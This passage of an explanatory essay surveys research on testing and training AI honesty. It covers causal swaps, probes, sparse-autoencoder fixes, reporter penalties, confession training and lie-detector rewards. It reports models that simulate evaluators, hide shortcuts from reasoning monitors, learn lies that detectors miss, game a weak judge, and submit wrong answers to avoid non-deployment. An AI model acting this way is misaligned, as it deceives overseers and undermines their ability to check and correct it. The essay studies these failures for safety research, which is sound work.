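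Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure the degree of fit instead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual metric, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of swaps that have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

Suppose the reviewer is really a simulator that expects the engineer to agree with it four times in five, and the team is testing the hypothesis that it reports its belief. Without any swaps, the hypothesis correctly predicts 80% of its answers. If the team swaps in the opposite belief and holds the evaluator model fixed, accuracy drops to 20%, because the answer matches the new belief only where the reviewer originally expected the engineer to disagree. If the team forgets to hold the evaluator model fixed, that model follows the new belief four times in five, and accuracy is back at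 80%.

The team also has to find the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a common method, distributed alignment search, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher decides how many dimensions of activity each variable gets, and training adjusts the map until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

This method can fail as a test of honesty. If those outputs are the reviewer's answers, the search will find whatever state controls the answers, which in a simulator is the evaluator model. The team would then label that state "belief" and the simulator would pass the test. To avoid this, the team should fit the map using the reviewer's choices and save its answers for the test.

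### Classifiers that give the same answers

Samuel Marks proposed a narrower problem in a 2024 post called *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in D. Only one of them works as intended, and the task is to identify it without any labelled example on which they differ. One of Marks's target cases recasts the translator and the simulator as a classifier that sorts statements by whether they are true and one that sorts them by whether smart humans think they are true.

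The post reports a solution to a much easier case, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and several co-authors. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could score perfectly by learning gender, and theirs mostly did learn gender.

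Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it. The researchers found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's output, inspected each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

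| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on the balanced data, although the researchers never used a labelled example of a male nurse or female professor. A commenter objected that they had interpreted the features using general web text, which does contain male nurses. Marks replied that the biased data alone would probably have been enough to interpret them, since a feature that fires only on female pronouns is easy to recognise.

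Marks expected the method to fail completely on truth, because a person inspecting features would have to distinguish a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans", and the two would fire on nearly the same text. The SmartVault seemed more hopeful, because a classifier that judges by the screen has to depend on the cameras for every input, and "cameras" is an easy feature to spot. Another commenter suggested a similar warning sign for question answering, a feature for how smart the questioner is that affects the model's choice of answer and not just its phrasing. This is very close to the dependence definition's condition on the evaluator model.

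Most of the follow-up work has studied the autoencoders rather than truth. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used more specialised autoencoders to improve the result on the same biographies. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the human's part and turned SHIFT into a score, which is the accuracy gained by removing features divided by the largest possible gain. The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) then adopted the score.

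Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the benchmark is a poor measure. On some settings, an autoencoder's score fell as it trained longer, and on artificial data with known features, the score could fall as the autoencoder improved. Chanin recommends dropping the benchmark, although *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it in November. The criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 result, where people read the features and accuracy on the balanced data was the outcome that mattered. But it means that a rising benchmark score is no evidence of progress towards the harder case.

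### Probes that follow something else

Both approaches start by locating a state, usually with a probe, but the probe may have learned to detect something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a truth probe on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned the game through rewards, the probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

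One might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or turned it upside down. But with allies the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe reads. With rivals they are always opposite. A probe that reads the required answer will therefore get the truth wrong nearly every time. When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of conversation, they scored 1.000 on the same recordings. (The prompt states the bit, so these probes may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt.)

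A truth probe trained only on questions that the evaluator gets right has the same fault. So its training data should include some questions that the evaluator gets wrong but the researchers can answer.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other stand-ins for truth. They built three sets of examples in which truth pulls against something that usually goes with it: how likely the model is to produce the answer, what the character it is playing believes, and whether the answer obeys instructions. In the last set, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one obeys the rule, "[11]".

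Each of the eight published probes they tried failed the test for at least one of the three stand-ins. Their own probe, whose training data included answers that were true but broke an instruction, passed all three tests. That is progress, but tests can rule out only the stand-ins someone has thought of, and these three did not include the evaluator's opinion.

### Unnatural activity and backup routes

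Interventions avoid some of this, but they can put the network into a condition it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention all do this to some extent.

They give a small worked example. A circuit adds up the activity of three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. On natural inputs, the first unit responds to one kind of A, the second to the other kind, and the third never responds at all. The researcher computes the average difference between A inputs and B inputs and adds it to a B input:

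[0, 0, 1, 0] + [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5] = [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5].

The third unit computes the first two numbers minus the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Here it gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two units stay at zero. The circuit now outputs "class A", as the researcher hoped, but through a path that no natural input activates. Adding a "there is a bug" direction to the code reviewer could make it report a bug in the same misleading way.

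Copying real activity from another run is safer than adding an artificial direction, but it can still put the network in an unnatural state. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of a state at the far right with the vertical position of a state at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, well outside the circle. The honesty test is especially vulnerable to this problem because it combines a belief from one run with an evaluator model from another. If the engineer nearly always agrees with the reviewer, the network has almost never been in the combined states that distinguish a translator from a simulator.

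When training the map, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In one language model experiment, this made the altered states more natural without making the swaps less accurate. They stress that the penalty reduces the risk of activating an unused route but doesn't eliminate it. The team can also look for rare natural cases in which the reviewer expects the engineer to disagree, and check that the reviewer behaves the same way then as after a swap.

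Disabling part of a network can also fail to reveal that an answer depended on it, because other parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer seemed to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.3.

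A backup route for the belief, like the duplicate copies described earlier, could make an honest reviewer look dishonest. A backup route for the evaluator model would be more dangerous, because the team could disable that model, see little change and wrongly clear a dishonest reviewer.

Disabling part of a model may reveal little, even when that part is a good predictor of the model's behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Models with attention heads that tracked how the brackets nested usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings too. Yet in one version of the experiment, disabling the heads did not change the models' behaviour on those strings.

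### Too many descriptions

Even if all the swaps succeed and the algorithm "form a belief, then report it" fits the network, other algorithms may fit it too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail, so a circuit has more than one interpretation, and that an interpretation doesn't determine which circuit implements it. Sutter and colleagues cite a stronger finding by Méloux and colleagues, who showed that many algorithms can match the same network.

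Some differences between descriptions are harmless. One might have the reviewer report its belief directly and another might add a draft in between, but the reviewer is honest under both. Differences matter when two descriptions disagree about what a state stands for. Suppose that in every program the team tries, the engineer's verdict after a week of testing matches the reviewer's belief. Then a state labeled "there is a bug" in one description could equally well be labeled "the engineer will eventually find a bug" in the other. Every swap would give the same result under both, and the team could tell them apart only by trying programs with bugs that the engineer never finds.

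The problem is much worse if the map from activity to variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match *any* network that solves a task to *any* algorithm for it.

They also showed this in practice by testing language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. The map itself was performing the computation that the researchers would have attributed to the network.

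This didn't happen with simple linear maps, where only the trained model came close to a perfect fit. But a network may not store its beliefs in a linear form, so a team that allows only linear maps may miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose which maps to allow. A team can at least fix the type of map in advance and try it on an untrained copy of the network, because the test is worthless if the untrained copy also passes as "honest".

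### The shortage of known lies

Before anyone relies on such a test, researchers should try it on systems they already know to be honest or dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

The first is that a false statement may be a reflex instead of a strategy. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without scheming, as an opossum plays dead. This distinction matters a great deal to Smith and colleagues, who want to detect strategic deception. It matters much less here, because a reflex that replaces the believed answer with another one also breaks the dependence on belief.

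Role-play is harder to dismiss. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply as a scene from a thriller, with descriptions of its own posture and gaze. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

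The most serious problem for the dependence definition is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. It was not hard to talk out of the claim when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen. After the MASK prompts, telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always got it to call itself Gemini again. So a statement that contradicts what a model says elsewhere may be a lie, a performance or a new belief, and a researcher who labels all three as lies will be testing the lie detector against wrong labels.

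Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents to give it a known belief, but the belief sometimes doesn't take hold, so they have to check. They can use the model's written reasoning as the label, but a detector tested that way may only pick up deception that the model puts into words. Agents that act as well as talk offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their assertions, while ordinary conversation provides only more text. The swapping test has an advantage because it identifies beliefs through choices and can run without any labelled lies, but it still has to be tried on a few known simulators to show that it can detect them.

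### Three thousand swaps without a failure

Assume that the team has solved all of this. They make 3,000 random swaps, and every answer comes out as the definition predicts. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. That is just enough to meet a tolerance of one altered answer in a thousand. For a tolerance of one in a million they would need about three million swaps. And if violations do occur once in a million cases, 3,000 swaps have only a 0.3% chance of turning one up.

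The bound applies only to the mix of programs and swaps that the team sampled from. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the same point about interventions in general. In one of its experiments, a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each internal variable had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure is correct only for its own swap rate. Likewise, 3,000 successes on the old mix establish nothing about a program in an unfamiliar language or an engineer with new instructions.

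The bound also depends on the team having fixed the number of swaps in advance. If they watch the results and stop when things look good, the ordinary calculation no longer holds, and they need intervals that remain valid however often they look. Asiaee provides these, along with a way to sample likely failures more often and then reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to the original mix. No amount of sampling can show that the state the team labelled "belief" is a belief. Asiaee makes the same point about the method as a whole, which estimates a quantity reliably but doesn't establish whether that quantity describes the real causal structure.

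### Looking for the right route or the wrong one

A guarantee for new inputs would have to come from understanding how the network works. One way to get such a guarantee is to collect positive evidence that the intended route produces the answers. This doesn't require listing all the ways a system could be dishonest. Showing that the belief determines the answer, and that nothing else can, would rule out the evaluator simulator and every other alternative, including those nobody has imagined.

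Current methods can show that a route accounts for most of a model's behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that it accounts for all of it. Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 Small's normal behaviour on a name-completion task returned when researchers restored certain attention heads in a disrupted run. Three heads recovered 96.4% and thirteen recovered 97.2%. The other ten hardly seem to matter on that task, but the score doesn't show whether they take over on other tasks. The remaining 3% could also include the effect of a simulator that acts only when the engineer is about to miss a bug.

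Fully explaining a large model is far beyond reach. The Alignment Research Center offers the networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, which have only 8 to 1,408 parameters, as hard cases for understanding a network completely.

Alternatively, the team can look for routes that shouldn't be there, as SHIFT does. This requires less understanding of the network, since one clear case of the evaluator model changing the content of an answer is enough to refute a claim of honesty. It should work best against a system that simulates the evaluator all the time, because the route is active on every question. It works worst against a reviewer that reports its belief on ordinary programs and switches to the engineer's view only on rare ones, because the team may never see the second route in use. They may also see it and fail to recognise it, as Marks feared with "true according to smart humans".

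Whichever the team chooses, it should commit to predictions before running the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks that claims about a network's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A description that the team adjusts after each unexpected result meets none of these standards.

The last clause of the definition suggests a way to detect influences other than the belief without knowing what they are. The team can hold the belief and every step between it and the answer fixed, vary the rest of the network's activity within its natural range, and check whether the reviewer's assertions change. A change would reveal another influence. But this depends on the team correctly identifying the route from belief to answer. If they mistakenly include part of the evaluator model in that route, they will hold that part fixed too and miss its influence.

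## Can training make answers depend on belief?

Rewarding correct answers is not enough, because an evaluator simulator earns the same reward as a direct translator wherever the evaluator is right. Developers need to find some other difference between the two and reward that. Christiano and colleagues looked for one in the reporter's structure, such as its size or speed. Training would then minimise

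question-answering loss + penalty.

As long as the owners' labels contain no mistakes, training selects the reporter with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues rejected a penalty if they could describe any possible predictor, however unlikely, for which training would still select the simulator.

### Size and speed

Penalising complexity should favour the translator over the simulator only when the predictor's concepts are close enough to human ones. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Suppose the owners ask how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation gets longer at each lower level, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point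 the simulator becomes simpler, even for a reporter that answers only this question.

Penalising computation time looks better, because the simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. The penalty still fails if the training questions involve only easy reasoning. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because both reporters could be unable to answer them if, for example, they require reading an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would slow down the simulator much more than the translator.

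Neither penalty concerns dependence on belief. Each would favour the translator only where it happened to be cheaper.

### Reading what the predictor computes late

Another penalty is much closer to the dependence definition, because it concerns where the reporter gets its answer. The predictor computes the footage last, because its task ends once it has predicted what the camera will show. The simulator needs the footage, or at least enough information to predict what the owners will conclude from it. The translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier.

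Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. They added a penalty for the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could avoid the first penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

Suppose a robber puts a fake picture of the vault in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. The predictor needs 50 units of computation to predict that he takes the diamond, and 100 in total to predict that the rip will be visible. The translator can answer "no" after 50 units. The simulator needs all 100, because what the owners will believe depends on whether the rip is visible.

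The penalty fails because the predictor can work out what the owners will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a more careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. If the predictor infers the rigging after 10 units, it can already predict that the owners will think he hasn't taken the diamond, but not yet whether he will.

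A reporter can take advantage of this by stopping at whichever conclusion it reaches first. It answers "yes" if it can show that the diamond will stay *or* that the owners will think so, and "no" if it can show that the diamond will go. If we ignore the cost of searching for these arguments, the charges are:

| What happens | Translator | Shortcut reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Fake picture rips after the theft | No, 50 units | No, 50 units |
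| Camera rigged, but the robber loses his nerve | Yes, 50 units | Yes, 10 units |
| Camera rigged and diamond stolen | No, 50 units | Yes, 10 units |

The owners judge the top two cases correctly, so both can appear in the training data. The shortcut reporter and the translator both answer those cases correctly, but the shortcut reporter's average penalty is 30 units, compared with 50 for the translator, so training selects the shortcut reporter. It then gives the wrong answer in the last case.

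The shortcut reporter resembles the eager code reviewer, which reports a bug if it either believes there is one or expects the engineer to think so. In both, a model of the evaluator can produce the answer without the belief. The order of computation is a poor guide to which of the two produced the answer, because a network need not compute its model of the evaluator late. In the swapping experiments with sycophantic answers, the user's opinion took effect in Llama 3.1 8B several layers before the model retrieved its own answer.

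### Swapping predictors and comparing stories

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with a different predictor. The simulator only needs to find the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents footage the same way. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

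A simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorising the predictor may take little space. For example, a predictor that simulates physics could contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws, so its description would be short even though translating from it was complicated.

Comparing answers across situations might also expose a simulator. Suppose two futures are nearly identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious. But a more sophisticated simulator could work out which checks the owners can apply and give answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues describe their case against penalizing such inconsistencies as far from conclusive, since keeping false answers consistent might take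 more computation than telling the truth.

### Making honest answers pay for themselves

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to remove the simulator's advantage in simplicity, which he measured by the number of bits needed to specify a system. In his illustration, the AI's model of the world takes about a trillion bits. A simulator needs another 1,000 bits and a translator another 10,000. The simulator needs fewer because the world model already contains people who understand the language, so it only has to locate what they would say, while the translator has to specify again what the language means.

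Christiano's scheme builds a system that can answer in both ways, and does so in two stages. The first stage specifies the translator, the simulator and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the translator and the simulator agree on the training questions. Very few models of people would use language in exactly the way the translator does. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the condition supplies 10,000 bits of information about people that nobody has to specify separately. The total is

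(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits,

the same as for the simulator alone. Information about language now pays for part of the model of people, so the system no longer has to specify the same thing twice.

This only makes the translator and the simulator equal. To favour the translator, Christiano suggested adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a more careful process gets right. A simulator of ordinary labellers would fail on these questions. He hoped that a simulator of the careful process, though it would answer them correctly, would be complicated enough that training would favour the translator.

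Evan Hubinger worked on the scheme with Christiano and described its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One problem is that the calculation leaves out the information needed to specify which parts of the system belong to which stage. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this problem.

A dishonest system can also exploit the condition by replacing "the two ways of answering agree" with "the world model predicts one part of each training example from another". That would determine much of the world model, so little more of it would need to be specified. An honest system could impose both conditions, but if they supply some of the same information about language, that information reduces what is left to specify only once.

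To fix this, Hubinger applied the condition to all possible inputs instead of the training data. That largely blocks the trick with the training examples, but people can't understand every possible input, so the condition has to apply only where a person *should* understand the question. A model in which people have "rocks for brains" then easily satisfies the condition, because those people understand nothing and the two ways of answering never have to agree.

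Suppose one in 2^100 random models of people is like this. The condition then rules out so little that it saves at most 100 bits, and the honest system takes at least N + 10,900 bits, compared with N + 1,000 for the simulator. Hubinger judged the problem basically fatal to this version of the scheme.

### Rewarding answers that respond to the facts

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Three of the approaches come close to certain conditions in the dependence definition.

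The simplest approach is to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening in the vault. If two futures differ in what happens to the diamond but produce the same footage, the translator's answer changes but the evaluator model's doesn't, because the owners' conclusion depends on the footage. Holding the footage fixed therefore rewards something like a direct effect of belief. But this approach doesn't check the content of the answer. The reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed also scores well because its answers vary a great deal.

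A more careful version requires the answers to be useful to a second AI, which might have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from them. The reporter could then encode information in its choice of words. If the developers removed differences in wording, it could encode the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second AI would learn the code, so the answers could be useful to it without telling the owners anything about the diamond.

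Abram Demski's proposal is closer to the swapping test for the code reviewer:

1. The owners choose a change, such as "suppose the diamond had been stolen".
2. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter say so.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that follows from the change.
4. The owners ask the reporter other questions and judge whether the answers fit.

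The owners specified the theft, so they know about it even if the new footage hides it. A simulator that uses only the footage may therefore contradict what they know.

However, a simulator could reserve one part of the predictor's activity as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates an owner watching the footage. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter interprets this as a code for "the diamond was stolen" and simulates an owner who has been told so. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than altering everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so a search for the smallest change would find it. If the predictor also stores facts about the diamond in no fixed place, it isn't clear how to make a genuine change.

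Rewarding a network for passing the swapping test could teach it to recognise swapped states, which are often unnatural, and to answer from its belief only when it detects one.

Other entrants wanted to keep the reporter from modelling minds, for example by penalising it if another model can use its internal activity to predict how people behave. A simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its model of the owners so that no other model could use it. The penalty could also hurt honest systems, because a translator needs the owners' concepts and may need a model of the listener to choose its words.

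All these counterexamples assume that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating in at least one possible world. One such world is enough to refute a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how real networks behave. A language model learns from human writing, so it may share enough of our concepts for translation to be easy.

### Teaching models to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 385 simple factual questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the reply in the training data was always honest. The model learned to make mistakes and to admit them when asked.

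The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with secret instructions. In one, it booked flights for conference visitors while following instructions to favour American Airlines, whose flights cost far more, and to keep this confidential. When asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never confessed to one when it had none. Training raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Training didn't stop the model from pursuing the hidden objectives.

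Another of their experiments comes closest to separating truth from belief. They selected hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They used one training set to teach it to call the true answer true and its usual answer false, and another to teach it the reverse, which matched what it apparently believed. Training on the truth mostly eliminated the improvement on tasks with hidden objectives, while training on the model's apparent beliefs restored much of it.

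This is good evidence that the honesty that carried over relates to the model's own view rather than to correctness. But it is only evidence that the model's admissions match its beliefs, which the researchers inferred from repeated answers. They didn't alter a belief to see whether the admission changed, so the evidence doesn't establish that admissions causally depend on beliefs.

The confessions about hidden objectives are even weaker evidence. The objectives were written in the prompt, so the model could confess by repeating that text. It also confessed whether or not it had completed the objective. Confessing meant disobeying the instruction to keep quiet, and on a separate test, the trained model followed the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the confessions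 but was probably not the main cause.

Strangely, the method also requires teaching the model to give false answers. When the researchers trained only the admissions, most of the benefit disappeared. The original model already judged false answers correctly 99% of the time, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Teaching it to give false answers, with no training on admissions, reduced its accuracy on these judgments to 72%.

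Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, found that the original recipe raised the model's error rate from 9% to 43% on factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer. When they trained on mistakes the model already made instead of false answers it would never give, the error rate fell to 11%, but the honesty didn't generalize nearly as well.

In one test, models were prompted to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. Models trained on supplied falsehoods admitted a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For models trained on their own mistakes, the gap was 5 points, about the same as with no training.

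Chaurasia and colleagues suspect that training carries over when reports agree with the model's beliefs, but they couldn't inspect GPT-4.1's internal activity to check. The model may believe its own mistakes, in which case training it to call them false would teach it to contradict its beliefs. That explanation would fit the earlier experiment on hard questions, but the results were nearly the same for mistakes the model made 13% of the time and mistakes it made 65% of the time.

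In 2025, a team at Anthropic found that general honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that differed from the training data. Three of the five used models that had been separately trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that such models often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a false answer learned in training with a correct one, without restoring any dependence on belief.

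Models may not have one general disposition toward honesty for such training to strengthen. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on statements that contradicted their knowledge had only a weak effect on unrelated kinds of dishonesty.

### A separate channel for confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried, which trains a model to report on its answers without trying to change the answers themselves. After answering, the model writes a report listing what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did it. A judge rewards the report only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it confesses to cheating.

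Training might make a model's confessions honest because admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it maximises its reward by cheating. In its confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge half the time. But if pointing to the line that fools the tests convinces the judge more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a denial.

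OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted words badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the bad letters. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted the failure in nearly all of them.

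This is an encouraging result for faults that are easy to prove once someone points them out, but it doesn't show that the confession came from a belief. The model earns its reward by writing what the judge accepts as honest, so if a false report were more convincing than a true one, the same training would favour the false report. The improvement elsewhere may also be partly due to thoroughness, since the model failed to confess more often because it was confused than after intentional misbehaviour.

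In one test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. A reader could already find the wrong answers in the transcript and most needed the model to report its motive.

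The confessing model can use the internal activity that produced its answer, as well as the text. Barak and colleagues proposed comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so. If the model did better on its own answers, that would suggest that its confessions draw on internal states. Researchers would still have to alter those states to find out whether the relevant one was a belief.

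It isn't clear that a separate channel helps. Anthropic's team trained models to answer honestly inside a marked block, and none of their variants beat simply training the assistant to be more honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest channel more firmly by putting an honest persona in a small set of added weights, which the developers switch off while the main model answers. Training the persona therefore can't damage the main model or make its answers honest.

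### Separating facts from testimony

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called a Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes instead of imitating or pleasing people, and would answer questions with explicit probabilities. Most important for honesty, it would treat "someone said that p" and "p" as separate claims.

Suppose the training data contain a Victorian doctor's statement that bad air causes cholera. An ordinary language model learns to predict such sentences. The proposed system would treat the sentence as evidence about what the doctor wrote, and would have a separate variable for whether bad air causes cholera. If a patient asked what causes cholera, the system would report the probability that bad air does. In effect, the design tries to separate belief from evaluator model before training starts.

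It is difficult to ensure that each variable matches its label. If nearly all the evidence about cholera comes from what people have written, a variable labelled "bad air causes cholera" could instead represent "a careful expert would say that bad air causes cholera". The two would fit the data equally well wherever careful experts are right. Proved theorems and direct measurements could tie some variables to the facts, but the system would still have to distinguish between a claim and what an expert would say on questions that nobody can check. This is a design for honesty, and researchers would need to alter the two variables separately to find out whether a trained system had kept them distinct.

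### Rewarding an internal reading

If researchers can use a probe to read what a model represents as true, they could reward answers that agree with the probe. Training could then make the model's answers match its beliefs, as intended. But it could just as well change the model's internal activity so that the probe reads "true" whenever the model says something false. Both changes raise the reward, and a developer who measures only the agreement between probe and answer could not tell which had happened.

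Google reported a similar effect in written reasoning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Written reasoning is an output and may be easier to change than a belief the model needs for its work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to probes.

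Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the idea with a detector, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity in the middle layer of a small Llama model. They built 65,000 examples, each with a prompt that gives an assistant some facts, a user's question about them, a truthful reply, and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

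In their scheme, a truthful reply is worth 1 point, a lie that the detector catches −1, and a lie that it misses 2. If the detector catches a share p of lies at random, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is less than 1 once p exceeds one third. Even a mediocre detector would then make honesty the better policy. But a model that can try out many replies may discover which lies the detector misses, and those are worth 2 points every time.

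The results depended on how much the model could explore. Some models trained by reinforcement learning on replies they generated themselves deceived users more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to an earlier version of itself. Training only on fixed pairs of replies kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

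The detector read only the *original* model's activity, and only while the researchers were labelling the examples. The model in training therefore couldn't get more reward by changing its own internal states. It could evade the detector only by writing lies that the original model's activity didn't reveal. So the experiment tests evasion through wording, but doesn't show what would happen if the detector read the network being trained. The experiment also counted a reply as deceptive if it contradicted the facts in the prompt, which measures whether the reply matches those facts, not whether it depends on the model's beliefs.

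Reading beliefs from a frozen copy of the model keeps training from distorting the reading, but the copy may lack what the trained model has since learned. The lie detector also has to work on any new lies that training produces. Anthropic found cases in which fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned detectors. Pressure to avoid detection would push a model towards the kinds of lie its detector is bad at catching.

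A safer arrangement would use a probe of the model's beliefs for reward and keep a second measure, inferred from the model's choices, only for checking. If training had strengthened the link between belief and answer, altering the belief should change both the model's choices and its answers. If training had only changed the probe's reading, the probe and the answers would agree with each other, but the choices would still follow the old belief.
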